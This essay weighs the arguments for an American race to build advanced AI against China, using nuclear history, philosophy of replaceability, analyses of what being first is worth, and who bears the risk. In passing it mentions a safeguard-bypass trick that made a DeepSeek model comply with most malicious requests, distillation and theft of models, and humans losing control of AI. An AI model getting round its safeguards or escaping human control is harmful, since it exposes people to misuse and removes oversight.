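American governments have made this kind of forecast before. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. The fear of a German bomb started the American project. It was a reasonable fear, because two chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission only eight months earlier and Germany had some of the best physicists in the world.

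By 1942 the German army had concluded that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and the German work shrank to a modest effort to build a reactor. The Allies did not learn this until November 1944, when an American scientific mission reached Strasbourg and went through the papers of a leading German physicist. The papers showed that Germany was nowhere near having a bomb. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, later recalled telling an American officer how wonderful it was that they would not need to use their own bomb. The officer replied that if they had such a weapon, they would use it.

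Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, where the Americans were designing the atomic bomb, had joined the work solely because he thought only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using a German one. When he learned late in 1944 that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, he asked to leave. He left that December, but hardly anyone else did. The Americans tested a bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, and dropped two on Japan in August. Rotblat wrote forty years later that the most common reason his colleagues gave for staying was scientific curiosity. Others hoped the bomb would shorten the war with Japan.

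Ending that war may or may not have been a good reason to build the bomb, but it was a different reason from the fear of a German bomb, and the people in charge never decided afresh whether it was good enough. By then the project had factories, a budget and more than 100,000 workers, which were enough to keep it going without the German threat.

Something similar happened with missiles. In 1957 the US Air Force forecast that the Soviet Union would have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1960, according to *Гонка ИИ выходит из-под контроля*, Minval Politika's summary of a Foreign Policy article. The Air Force had estimated what Soviet factories could produce, not what Soviet leaders had ordered. John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. Satellite photographs soon showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful of the missiles, but the United States still deployed a thousand of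 its new Minuteman missiles.

These cases do not show that rivals are usually harmless. In September 1949 American intelligence thought the Soviet Union would most probably have an atomic bomb in mid-1953, although the Soviets had tested one three weeks earlier. But the Soviet physicists had copied the American design, which spies had passed to them from Los Alamos, so the American project had helped to create the threat that people feared.

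An American government in 2026 could easily repeat the mistake Rotblat's colleagues made. It should keep checking whether China is racing, rather than ask once and spend several years building on the basis of that answer. The people who want to build should also say what they would do if they learned that China had stopped, because if they would carry on unchanged, China is not their reason for building.

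### George the chemist

Suppose the forecast is right and a rival would build advanced AI anyway. Does that excuse a state for building it? The philosopher Bernard Williams made this kind of question famous in 1973 with a story about a chemist in *A Critique of Utilitarianism*.

George has just finished his doctorate and cannot find work. His health is poor, he has small children, and his wife's job is straining the family. An older colleague offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George declines because he opposes such weapons. The colleague replies that the laboratory will continue without him, and that the post will go to another young chemist who has no such scruples and will pursue the research with much greater zeal. He admits that he wants George in the post partly to keep this other chemist out.

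If only results matter, George should take the job, because his family would be better off and the weapons would advance more slowly. Williams thought this was the wrong answer, or at least that it came far too easily. He held that each person has a special responsibility for what he himself does, which differs from his responsibility for what he fails to stop others doing. George's opposition to these weapons is one of the commitments that make him who he is. Asking him to drop it because of what another chemist would do treats him as a channel for other people's plans.

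George's story fits an engineer deciding whether to work for an AI company better than it fits a government. A minister who put her own integrity first while a rival gained power over her citizens would be sacrificing their safety. But that does not make the replaceability argument sound for governments. Britain's slave traders argued that if Britain gave up the trade, France and others would take it over. They were right about the others to some extent, but that did not excuse Britain, because buying and selling people is wrong whoever does it.

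Building advanced AI does not seem wrong in that way, so a rival's intentions matter, but only as one fact among others about what would happen if the state held back.

### Glover's beans and French submarines

Jonathan Glover took up the subject in his 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". He was more sympathetic than Williams to the idea that results are what matter, and less sympathetic to the wish to stay morally pure for its own sake. But he thought people were much too quick to say that their own act made no difference.

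In Glover's best-known example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are about to eat lunch, each from a bowl of a hundred beans. Each bandit takes one bowl, and the villagers go hungry. The bandits begin to feel guilty, so on their next raid each of them takes a single bean from every bowl. The villagers go just as hungry as before, but none of them can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit can claim to have harmed nobody. Glover concluded that someone who contributes to a harm does a fraction of it, even when nobody could notice that fraction.

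The beans example applies to AI where several companies each add a little to a shared danger. Each can truthfully say that the race would be much the same without it. If that excused them all, half a dozen companies could together cause a disaster without any of them doing anything wrong.

Being replaceable is different from contributing only a small share, and the arms trade offers an example. In the early 1970s, people who wanted Britain to sell weapons to apartheid South Africa argued that France would sell them if Britain refused. That was true for years. But in November 1977 the UN Security Council made an arms embargo compulsory for every country, and France, which had voted for it, refused to deliver two submarines and two warships that it was building for the South African navy. The argument had become false, partly because enough other governments had stopped selling. South Africa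 built up its own arms industry instead, so the embargo made weapons more expensive and slower to get but did not end the supply.

The AI industry had its own case in 2018, when about 4,500 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone images. Google decided not to renew it. Palantir took over the work, and Google later returned to military contracts, as Xue and Guo describe. Anyone relying on the replaceability argument would have predicted most of this correctly. But the protest also led Google to publish principles that ruled out work on weapons, and it showed other engineers that they could refuse. Whether the protest was worth a lost contract depends on how much those effects mattered, which the replaceability argument doesn't address.

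### What a 70% chance leaves out

The usual mistake about replaceability is to treat a likely replacement as a certain one. Suppose a government estimates that if it abstains, there is a 70% chance that a rival will build advanced AI within three years. That leaves a 30% chance that no rival will, but officials are likely to summarise the estimate as "they will build it anyway" and conclude that abstaining would change nothing.

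The effect of abstaining also depends on what would happen if the government tried to build advanced AI. Suppose it would have a 95% chance of succeeding within three years, and would finish first. Abstaining would then raise the chance that nobody has advanced AI in three years from 5% to 30%.

Suppose that there is also a 10% chance of disaster if this government builds advanced AI, and that we count only what happens within the three years.

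| What happens | Chance that someone builds | Chance of disaster if they do | Overall chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state builds | 95% | 10% | 9.5% |
| The state abstains, and the rival is equally careful | 70% | 10% | 7% |
| The state abstains, and the rival is half as careful | 70% | 20% | 14% |

Abstaining lowers the risk by about a quarter if the rival is equally careful, but raises it by nearly half if the rival is twice as likely to cause a disaster. The two policies are equally risky when the rival's chance of causing a disaster is just under 14%. So even when replacement is more likely than not, the decision depends on what the replacement would be like. The colleague's wish to keep the zealous chemist out of the laboratory was therefore a better argument than the claim that the job would go to someone else anyway.

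The table leaves out a great deal. The rival might finish in the fourth year. Abstaining would then only have delayed the danger, and the value of the delay would depend entirely on what people did with it. A rival's victory could also be bad for reasons other than accidents. But people who say that abstaining changes nothing usually haven't made even this limited comparison.

The 70% also has to be the rival's chance of success if the state abstains, but the government can observe only the rival's speed while the state is racing. ChinaTalk has estimated that Chinese companies would be about twice as far behind without American leaders to follow, so a forecast based on their present speed would exaggerate what they could do alone. The forecast could also be too low, because a rival that sees a chance to win might put in far more effort than it does now.

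Abstaining also gives other governments some evidence that a state does not want to dominate them, while announcing a race gives them evidence that it does. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969 without waiting for anyone else, and a treaty banning them followed in 1972, though the Soviet Union secretly broke it.

A forecast that a rival will build advanced AI can be self-fulfilling. Suppose each of two states will build it if it thinks the other probably will, and will hold back otherwise. If each puts the chance that the other will build at 60%, both build. Each then sees the other's data centres and concludes that its forecast was right. If each had put the chance at 40%, neither would have built, and those forecasts would have been right too.

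Not every race is like this. If one state wants to build advanced AI regardless of what the other does, the forecast that it will build is true, and reassuring it will achieve nothing. A government that relies on "they will build it anyway" ought to know which kind of rival it has. If its officials can't give a probability or a date, if their forecast stays the same whatever the rival does, or if they have never asked what the rival would do if their own side stopped, the government probably doesn't know.

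In 1792, the British prime minister William Pitt answered the slave traders' argument that other nations would carry on the trade if Britain stopped. He asked the House of Commons how the trade could ever end if every nation waited for all the others to agree, and pointed out that other nations could use Britain's conduct as their own excuse.

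## What is being first worth?

Even if a rival would build advanced AI anyway, a state has a reason to hurry only if finishing first gives it something that finishing second would not. The United States leads China by a few months, so advocates of building first have to explain how such a short lead could have decisive effects for decades.

The biggest prize would be a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in *Superintelligence* (2014) to mean a superiority large enough to achieve "complete world domination". Advocates of racing usually use milder language. Amodei has written of "robust military superiority", and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, has written of a "decisive economic and military advantage". Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis in 2025, cites both phrases and thinks they mean much the same thing as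 Bostrom's.

Mateusz points out that even if some possible AI system would let one country dominate the world, it doesn't follow that the United States could build such a system from where it stands today, or soon enough to justify the expense.

### How far ahead the United States is

In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, on a suite of benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions and tasks. Its combined result placed it about eight months behind the best American models that companies had released. In November 2025 CAISI had found that Kimi K2 Thinking, then the most capable Chinese model, also trailed the leading American ones.

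DeepSeek's own technical paper gave a smaller estimate, putting V4 three to six months behind, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. The Council cites estimates of roughly seven months, close to ChinaTalk's figure, and suggests that the gap may be widening because American companies use AI to speed up their own work. Since anyone can download V4, these figures also give a rough idea of how far open models trail closed ones.

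The comparisons leave out models that companies have not released, and a combined score can hide a smaller gap in one skill. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, so if Zhipu did match it by August, China took about four months to catch up at finding security flaws, a skill that armies and spies value highly.

### What six months amounts to

One way to measure AI progress is by the length of the tasks that models can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. Suppose this length doubles every four months. A six-month lead is then one and a half doublings, or a factor of about 2.8, so when the rival's best model can manage a ten-hour task, the leader's can manage a 28-hour one. A three-month lead would give a factor of about 1.7, and an eight-month lead would give a factor of 4.

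The leader does not become 2.8 times as powerful. Handling longer tasks is different from getting more work done, and a rival can often split a long task into short ones and have people combine the results. Much of a country's power also depends little on its models. Suppose a new military drone takes ten months to develop, with three for design and seven for building it, testing it and training soldiers to use it. Even if the better model made design 2.8 times as fast, which is a generous assumption, the drone would still take about eight months.

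The lead could sometimes matter more than the factor suggests. If breaking into a well-defended network is a 20-hour task, only the leader can do it at first, but at this pace the rival will be able to do it four months later. A lead of this size is decisive only if the leader can use those four months to do something the rival cannot undo.

### AI that improves AI

Many advocates of racing think recursive self-improvement would make a short lead decisive. They argue that once AI systems can do AI research as well as people, a company could run thousands of copies at high speed, and whoever started first would widen its lead.

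When progress speeds up, a leader can pull further ahead in capability without gaining any time on its rival. Suppose the rival follows the same path six months later, and progress along that path becomes ten times as fast. The leader is then ahead by what would have been five years of progress at the old pace, but the rival still reaches the same point in six months. For the lead to last, either something must stop the rival from following, or the leader must gain enough in those six months to act decisively before the rival gets there.

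The best reason to expect the lead to grow is that a shortage of chips could slow the rival down. AI systems that do research would run on chips, and the United States has far more good ones than China, so American companies could run more copies and progress faster.

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) doubt that self-improvement would be explosive. Most technologies become harder to improve as they advance, and in AI each equal step in performance has required multiplying the resources used. They expect hardware, industrial capacity and electricity to limit progress, and they think competitors would soon catch up once the competitors' own systems began to improve themselves. This is a good reason to doubt that growth would be explosive, but a weaker reason to expect China to catch up, because if hardware is the limit, it will most constrain the country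 with fewer chips.

Recursive self-improvement could turn a lead of months into a lasting advantage, but only if several uncertain things are all true. Mateusz is right that nobody knows what would start such a process or where it would stop. A government should not treat a lasting advantage as the normal result of being ahead.

### Imitation and theft

Rivals copy AI advances quickly. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model designed to reason through a problem before answering. OpenAI revealed little about its methods, but the release showed that the approach worked. DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. Arbel and Tokson also recall that Google published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google.

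Distillation makes imitation cheaper still. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Models can also be stolen outright, and Arbel and Tokson think that those in the networked data centres of private companies are easier to steal than nuclear secrets in classified buildings. They conclude that a leader that speeds up often speeds up its competitors too.

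But a company that distils a rival's model tends to stay a step behind. The leader could also keep its best model for its own researchers so that competitors couldn't distil it, though someone might still steal it. So imitation limits most leads without eliminating them.

Some technological leads have lasted for decades. Arbel and Tokson give the examples of stealth aircraft and the lithography machines that print the finest circuits on chips. Both depend on huge investment and on skills that engineers learn on the job, whereas AI methods spread through papers, public access to models, and researchers who change jobs. But AI runs on chips made with those lithography machines. If the United States and its allies have a lasting advantage in AI, it probably comes from their hold on chip production, which they would keep whether or not an American company was the first to build advanced AI.

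### Armies and the nuclear deterrent

Amodei fears that Chinese projects with a lead in AI could dominate democracies militarily, for instance with AI-driven drones. Bauschard, who quotes him, agrees that some advantages would be serious. The United States would be in real trouble if China could attack its weapons and infrastructure through computer networks, and American systems could neither stop the attacks nor recover from them. But the trouble would come from that specific gap in capability, which a general lead in AI need not include. To turn a lead of months into military dominance, a state would need enough weapons that work against an enemy who adapts, and it would need them before the enemy could copy them.

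Nuclear weapons make dominance much harder. James Fearon, a political scientist, explains why in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite safe from invasion, because it could destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating the enemy's army. AI would remove that protection from China or Russia only if it let its owner destroy their nuclear forces in one strike or stop nearly every weapon they launched.

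Fearon thinks neither is likely. An attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons almost simultaneously, in an operation with thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse. The defender could make this harder by adding decoys and disconnecting its command systems from outside networks. A cyberattack might disable those systems, but only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to follow it with force. Missile defence would also be difficult, because a country that feared its missiles would be shot down could build ones that change course unpredictably, send bombs by undersea drone, or smuggle them in as criminals smuggle drugs.

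This argument is strong for a lead of six months but weaker for superintelligence, because it relies partly on Fearon not seeing how anyone could do these things, and a much more capable mind might. He accepts that an AI able to control people's minds would be different, but considers the idea fanciful. He also thinks we can't usefully discuss policy if we may imagine AI having whatever powers we like. That is fair, but powers we haven't imagined could still be possible.

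Fearon's argument also applies only to the nine countries with nuclear weapons. Early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. Fearon accepts that the first armies to exploit advanced AI may make similar gains against opponents without nuclear weapons, or over territory that a nuclear power would not risk everything to keep. China might use better targeting to disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. Being first could therefore decide a particular war without giving anyone control of the world.

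Leaders may not believe this. In the same collection, Karl Mueller of RAND argues that the risk of war depends on what governments expect AI to do, regardless of what it can actually do. A state that thought it was about to lose its deterrent might attack while it still could.

### Growth, markets and standards

Advanced AI could also make the leader richer. Suppose it raises the leader's growth to 10% a year while the rival's stays at 4%. After six months, the leader's economy has gained about 3% on the rival's. The leader would have to keep growing that much faster for more than twelve years to double the size of its economy relative to the rival's. A lead of months therefore brings economic dominance only if the rival cannot copy the technology for a very long time, or if growth is far higher than it has ever been in any large economy. Even then, as Fearon points out, the leader's wealth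 would not let it conquer a country with secure nuclear weapons.

A company can sometimes turn an early start into a lasting monopoly through network effects, which make a product such as the telephone more useful as more people use it. Arbel and Tokson find few such effects in AI. Many users switch between models according to price and convenience, and the leading laboratories change places in the rankings from month to month. They acknowledge that this could change if some companies' models became much cheaper, faster or better at working without supervision than others.

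The power to set rules is harder to judge. The White House claims in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards". The history of the internet gives this some support. The United States created the internet, and its Commerce Department oversaw the internet's address system until 2016. But being the largest is different from being the first. Japan opened the first commercial cellular network in 1979, yet most of the world later adopted a European standard.

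An early start brings lasting control of standards only if other countries adopt the leader's technology and then find it expensive to switch. A follower with a cheaper product can prevent this. The White House thinks open models could become global standards in some areas. Chinese companies release many of these models, so China could set standards without being first.

### Invention and adoption

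The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries overtake one another mainly by spreading new technologies through their economies, and less by inventing them. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemistry, but the United States became the leading industrial power. Ding argues that this was because the United States spread machine tools and new manufacturing methods more successfully, helped by its many ordinary engineers. In the 1980s Japan dominated consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected its economy to overtake theirs. It never did, which Ding attributes to American businesses' wider use of computers.

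Those changes took decades. AI may spread faster, partly because it can help install itself, so Ding's history is an uncertain guide to the next ten years. But the obstacles he describes remain. Fearon imagines an AI that produces a brilliant design for drone swarms. People would still have to build the factories, settle thousands of small decisions and persuade officers with different aims to cooperate. Mueller expects armies and major economies to need more than a few years to absorb AGI. He suggests that China might be content to let the Americans develop it first, believing that China would make better use of it.

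Slow adoption can cancel a lead. Suppose American laboratories are seven months ahead, but the American army takes twelve months to put a new model into service and the Chinese army takes five. Both armies then start using equally good models on the same day.

### Then what?

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, asks advocates of racing what the winner does next. Suppose the United States builds AGI a year before China and shows the world that it can be done. China declares a national emergency and starts racing. For a year, only the United States has millions of AI workers. It could hack China's AI projects, bomb them, or share the technology to buy China off. It could also simply enjoy 10% growth until China caught up.

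Gwern doubts that advocates have chosen among these options, and suspects that governments would settle for whatever was easiest. Planning to ask the AI for a better idea does not count as an answer, because even a clever AI can't help if the government refuses to carry out the only plans that would work.

The United States has been in this position before, as the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until August 1949. In September 1945 its secretary of state, James Byrnes, went to London to negotiate over the peace, hoping that the bomb would make the Soviet Union more flexible. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, joked about the bomb and conceded almost nothing. Over the next four years the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe, rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy, and blockaded West Berlin for nearly a year. Gwern recalls that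 the mathematician John von Neumann favoured bombing Moscow at once, which might have preserved the monopoly but was never going to happen.

The American nuclear monopoly may have discouraged a Soviet attack on Western Europe, but it was weaker than it looked, because the United States had only about a dozen bombs in mid-1947. A state with advanced AI might use its advantage more easily, because it could shut down a rival's power stations without destroying a city. But it would still need to be willing to do this to a country that could retaliate, and the rival would have to believe it was willing.

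Amodei has given one of the fuller answers to Gwern's question. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) he proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies gains a clear advantage in AI. As Mateusz describes it, the coalition would combine military superiority with an offer to share the benefits of AI with countries that supported its aims. The plan is concrete and mostly avoids war, but it requires a lead long enough to assemble the coalition, make the offers and wait for other governments to accept them, which seems like a lot to do in seven months.

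Another reply is that the winner needs no plan, because the purpose of racing is only to stop someone else from dominating. That purpose is sensible, but a state can achieve it without being first, as long as it is close enough behind and well enough defended that nobody can exploit a lead against it. Bauschard wants democracies to have roughly this much capability, enough to deter aggression and protect themselves.

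The most practical use of a few months' lead may be defensive. A government that had a powerful model before its rivals could use it to find and repair software flaws in hospitals, banks and military networks, so that the rivals' models would do less harm when they arrived. Seven months is long enough to repair a good deal of software. This is a good reason to want a lead, though a much more modest one than world domination.

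### The claim in American strategy

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* recommended a new Manhattan Project to build AGI. The project would offer long contracts to AI and data centre companies and have priority in government supply. The commission defines AGI as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is close to superintelligence.

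The commission asserts in its executive summary that a country with a lead in key technologies, above all those with first-mover advantages, will tip the balance of power and profit far into this century. Applying this to AGI assumes that AGI is such a technology and that its benefits last for decades. The accompanying findings concern China's progress in chips, cloud computing, models and data, which helps to show how close the race is but not what winning it is worth. Mateusz notes that the journalist Garrison Lovely also criticised the commission for citing no evidence that the Chinese government intends to use AGI to gain a decisive advantage.

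In the introduction to its July 2025 plan, the White House expects the leading country to gain broad economic and military benefits and control of standards. It supports this mainly by comparing AI with the space race. Arbel and Tokson object that AI has no finish line like the Moon landing, which ended the space race. The White House also promises new drugs, new materials and translations of ancient scrolls. These are good reasons to want AI, but a country that came second could get the same benefits.

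The plan is better on adoption. The White House says slow adoption, especially in large, established organisations, is the main obstacle to making full use of AI. It wants the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to keep comparing how widely the United States and its rivals use AI for national security. An official who took this part seriously would worry less about which country had the best model and more about whether hospitals and supply depots were using AI.

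The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War (2026), adopted its own AI strategy on 9 January 2026. In the memorandum setting it out, Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race "for the foreseeable future, and therefore speed wins". He told the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Hegseth does not define alignment. In AI research, it means getting a system to pursue the aims that people intend, and Arbel and Tokson read his sentence that way.

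Hegseth says which risk is greater without estimating either, and he doesn't say how much speed would be enough. He also includes testing and certification among the areas where the department must remove obstacles to rapid deployment, although testing is how the department would find out whether a system was too imperfectly aligned to use.

The rest of the memorandum fits Ding's argument better than it fits the slogan. Hegseth treats adoption rates as decisive, and he wants the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release. A race that continues for the foreseeable future also gives a country a reason to keep up year after year, but little reason to take one enormous risk to be first.

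### Mistaking benchmarks for power

The most common mistake is to treat a lead on benchmarks as a lead in power. People who make it can say how many months ahead the United States is, but not what it could do to China, or prevent China from doing, in those months. They describe each new model as a shift in the balance of power and seldom mention factories, training or the time an army takes to change how it operates.

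Bauschard suggests asking whether an advantage works outside the benchmark, whether it can defeat the other side's countermeasures, whether the leader can deploy it at scale, and whether it will survive the next release. A government could answer some of these questions from its own records by noting, for each important new capability, how long the rival took to match it and how long each side's armed forces took to use it. If the rival usually catches up before the leader's forces are using the capability, being first has brought little military benefit.

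Bauschard also imagines an American company that releases the best model in September and a Chinese company that releases a better one in October. If benchmarks measured power, the balance of power would have shifted to China within a month, even if neither country had added a ship to its navy.

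## Would a rival's victory be worse, and who bears the risk?

Racing to build advanced AI is worthwhile only if it matters who builds it first. A moral defence of racing also requires that it matter to the whole world, and nearly four in five people live outside the United States and China.

### The case for a democratic lead

The fullest recent case for democracies to lead in AI is Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China. *2028* first argues that AI could do the work of the police, censors and informers dictators have always needed, whose numbers have limited how many people they could watch and punish. In Xinjiang, Chinese security agencies already use facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications to repress people on a scale that human officials alone could not manage. Better AI would make this repression cheaper and more thorough. China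 also exports the technology to other autocrats, so a Chinese lead could harm people far from China.

Anthropic also fears that China would use a lead to coerce other states. If a Chinese company had been first to build a model like Mythos, which can link the software flaws it finds into an attack, the Chinese government could have used it to get deeper into American infrastructure.

The country with the best AI would have the most say in the rules for using it. Anthropic wants elected governments to write those rules, and it doubts that Chinese developers take enough care. By 2025 only three of the 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results. When CAISI used a common trick for getting round safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

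Amodei expects authoritarian countries to keep building AI even if the democracies stop. He told ChinaTalk in early 2025 that he did not think those countries would use it very well. He also wanted the United States to have a lead, partly so that it could use some of it to work on safety.

Elections, courts and newspapers give citizens of a democracy ways to discover that their government is misusing AI and to stop it. Chinese citizens have far fewer. This difference matters a great deal even if Americans are no kinder than Chinese people, because whoever leads in AI will probably make serious mistakes that need correcting.

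### Repression at home and aggression abroad

A government can treat its own people terribly without threatening anyone else. Xinjiang shows how the Chinese government treats people under its control, but not how many more people it wants to control. Democracies can also behave badly abroad. The United States helped overthrow the governments of Iran in 1953 and Guatemala in 1954. In 2013 Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff, called off a state visit to Washington after learning that American intelligence had spied on her communications.

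China's conduct abroad is better evidence of what it might do to other countries than its conduct in Xinjiang. It claims Taiwan and has not ruled out taking it by force. In 2016 it rejected an international tribunal's ruling against its claims in the South China Sea. In 2020 it restricted imports of Australian barley and wine after Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of Covid-19. This record makes it reasonable to fear that China would use a lead in AI to bully its neighbours, but is much weaker evidence that China would try to rule the world.

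Bauschard accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he finds the grave danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national strength. If people lost control of AI, the winner's form of government would hardly matter.

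The moral version of the premise must include the 1.4 billion people who live in China, whom more efficient repression would harm greatly. But an American victory would spare them that harm only if it kept the Chinese government from ever getting similar AI, or changed the government. If China got similar AI seven months after the United States, its government could build the same surveillance state then. Amodei himself worries that even if no power could dominate the others, each could use AI to repress its own people.

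### Power inside the winning country

If AI can replace a dictator's police, it can also replace the people who might refuse to help an elected leader seize power. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Many of the soldiers were slow to carry out their orders, and members of parliament got inside and voted the decree down within hours. Drones that obeyed the president would have carried out those orders without delay.

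Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) describe this danger in general terms in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*. Automated security and surveillance could let a regime survive without support from the public or even the wider elite, and its members could then keep more of the country's wealth. If the first superintelligence gave its owner a decisive strategic advantage, that owner might determine the whole future. The owner could be a company or one person, even in a country that still held elections.

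Amodei ranks democracies with advanced AI second only to the Chinese Communist Party as a threat, and puts AI companies further down his list. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he considers using AI for mass surveillance and propaganda at home entirely illegitimate, and he worries that a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. But The Decoder also reports that Anthropic has a defence contract worth up to $200 million and supplies its models through Palantir, whose software American immigration officers use to track down migrants. The article warns that Anthropic's products could help strengthen autocracy at home.

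Racing could narrow the moral difference between the two sides that was supposed to justify the race, because a crash programme gives a government reasons to keep secrets, rely on a few contractors and treat objections as disloyal. A government that claims its victory would be better for the world should be able to name the people who could stop its own president from using the system against his opponents.

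### Who makes the claim, and who disputes it

Anthropic recommends tighter controls on chips, action against distillation and support for exports of American AI, all of which would help its business. The AI researcher Yann LeCun accuses the company of exaggerating risks to win regulations that would hold back open models, and Sacks has accused it of fearmongering to influence regulators. UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO’s Technological Adolescence* complains that Amodei treats the commercial race as a force of nature, although leaders like him choose to take part.

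It makes sense to check whether people with no commercial interest make the same claims. Independent support for the claim of repression in Xinjiang is easy to find. The UN human rights office concluded in 2022 that China's detention of Uyghurs and other Muslims there may amount to crimes against humanity. There is much less independent support for Anthropic's claim that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months and that this would be enormously advantageous.

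Chinese officials and newspapers tend to see talk of democratic leadership as an excuse for keeping China down. The *Global Times*, a newspaper the Communist Party controls, called the slowdown Amodei proposed in September 2026 an attempt to uphold Washington's "monopolistic hegemony" (quoted in Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). In its *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), the Chinese government said every country has an equal right to develop AI, whatever its political system, and opposed exclusive groups that obstruct others. These positions suit a country that is behind, and equality among states does not help a dissident in Xinjiang. Some Chinese critics are less combative. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, said in Paris in February 2025 that worsening relations between the two countries were making it harder to manage AI's risks together.

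Writers from countries outside both camps often distrust both. In *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020), the Ethiopian-born cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane compared the power that Western technology companies seek over African societies to traditional colonialism. In 2024, a UN advisory body found that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, belonged to none of the seven international AI governance efforts it examined. Such countries may not want either side to win, because a buyer can bargain for better terms when two suppliers are about equally good.

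### Comparing our best with their worst

People who argue about which side should win often compare the best use their own side could make of AI with the worst use the rival could make of it. Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028 come close to this. In one, the United States is far ahead, its AI brings extraordinary growth, and democracies use their lead to write good rules. In the other, China has almost caught up and the best models make automated repression possible. Neither scenario has the United States far ahead and its president abusing the lead. The scenarios therefore differ both in which country leads and in how well that country behaves, so readers can't tell how much depends on which country leads.

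A fair comparison gives each side a chance of behaving well and a chance of behaving badly. Suppose that good use of a lead is worth 100 points to the world and bad use is worth nothing. Suppose also that our side has a 75% chance of using a lead well and the rival has a 35% chance. Our victory is then worth 75 points on average and the rival's is worth 35, so the gap is 40 points. Someone who compares our best with their worst would put the gap at 100, and would accept two and a half times as much danger to avoid losing. (Models of races express a similar judgement as a single number, called enmity.)

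People who make this mistake describe their own country by its constitution and the rival by its police. They associate their own country's AI with cures for cancer and the rival's with prison camps, and they assume that their country's next five governments will be as restrained as the one they voted for. Critics of the United States can make the same mistake in reverse, by comparing China's official statements about equality with America's record in Guatemala.

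### How far a state may favour its own citizens

Nearly everyone thinks a government may put its own citizens first to some extent. It taxes them, they depend on it, and no other government will pay for their schools. Parents may favour their own children in much the same way, but a father who feeds his child before a neighbour's still may not push the neighbour's child into the road to clear a path for his own.

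The philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* (1988) that states often have to treat foreigners *more* carefully than citizens. A government may conscript its own young men, or take its citizens' land for a road if it pays them, but it may not do either to people in a neighbouring country. Special duties to citizens can therefore justify spending more on helping them, but they do not give a state a general permission to harm or endanger foreigners.

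This is why protecting citizens from harm differs from securing dominance for them. A state that wants protection could accept an equally secure rival, but one that wants dominance needs its rival to be unable to resist. Protection is a much better excuse for imposing some risk on outsiders, because they have the same interest in it and could claim the same right.

In practice, a government can move from one to the other without noticing. Anthropic says it wants to prevent authoritarian leadership, but it also hopes for a commanding and growing lead that would let democracies obtain favourable terms. The Decoder reports that Amodei wants democracies to use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". Many people would be glad to see the Chinese government fall, but Chinese officials would not read that phrase as a purely defensive plan.

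One way to tell whether a government wants more than protection is to ask whether it would keep pulling ahead even if it were confident that its rival could not attack or coerce it.

### People who never agreed to the risk

Bostrom and colleagues imagine a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. If someone builds a superintelligence that might kill everyone, she bears the risk too. Does exposing her to that risk wrong her even if no harm results?

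A person can wrong someone without hurting them. If a man puts one bullet in a revolver, spins the cylinder and pulls the trigger at a sleeping stranger's head, he has done something terrible even if the gun doesn't fire. But imposing a risk can't always be wrong, because every driver imposes a small risk of death on pedestrians. Asking everyone's permission would not work, since one person's refusal could stop all traffic.

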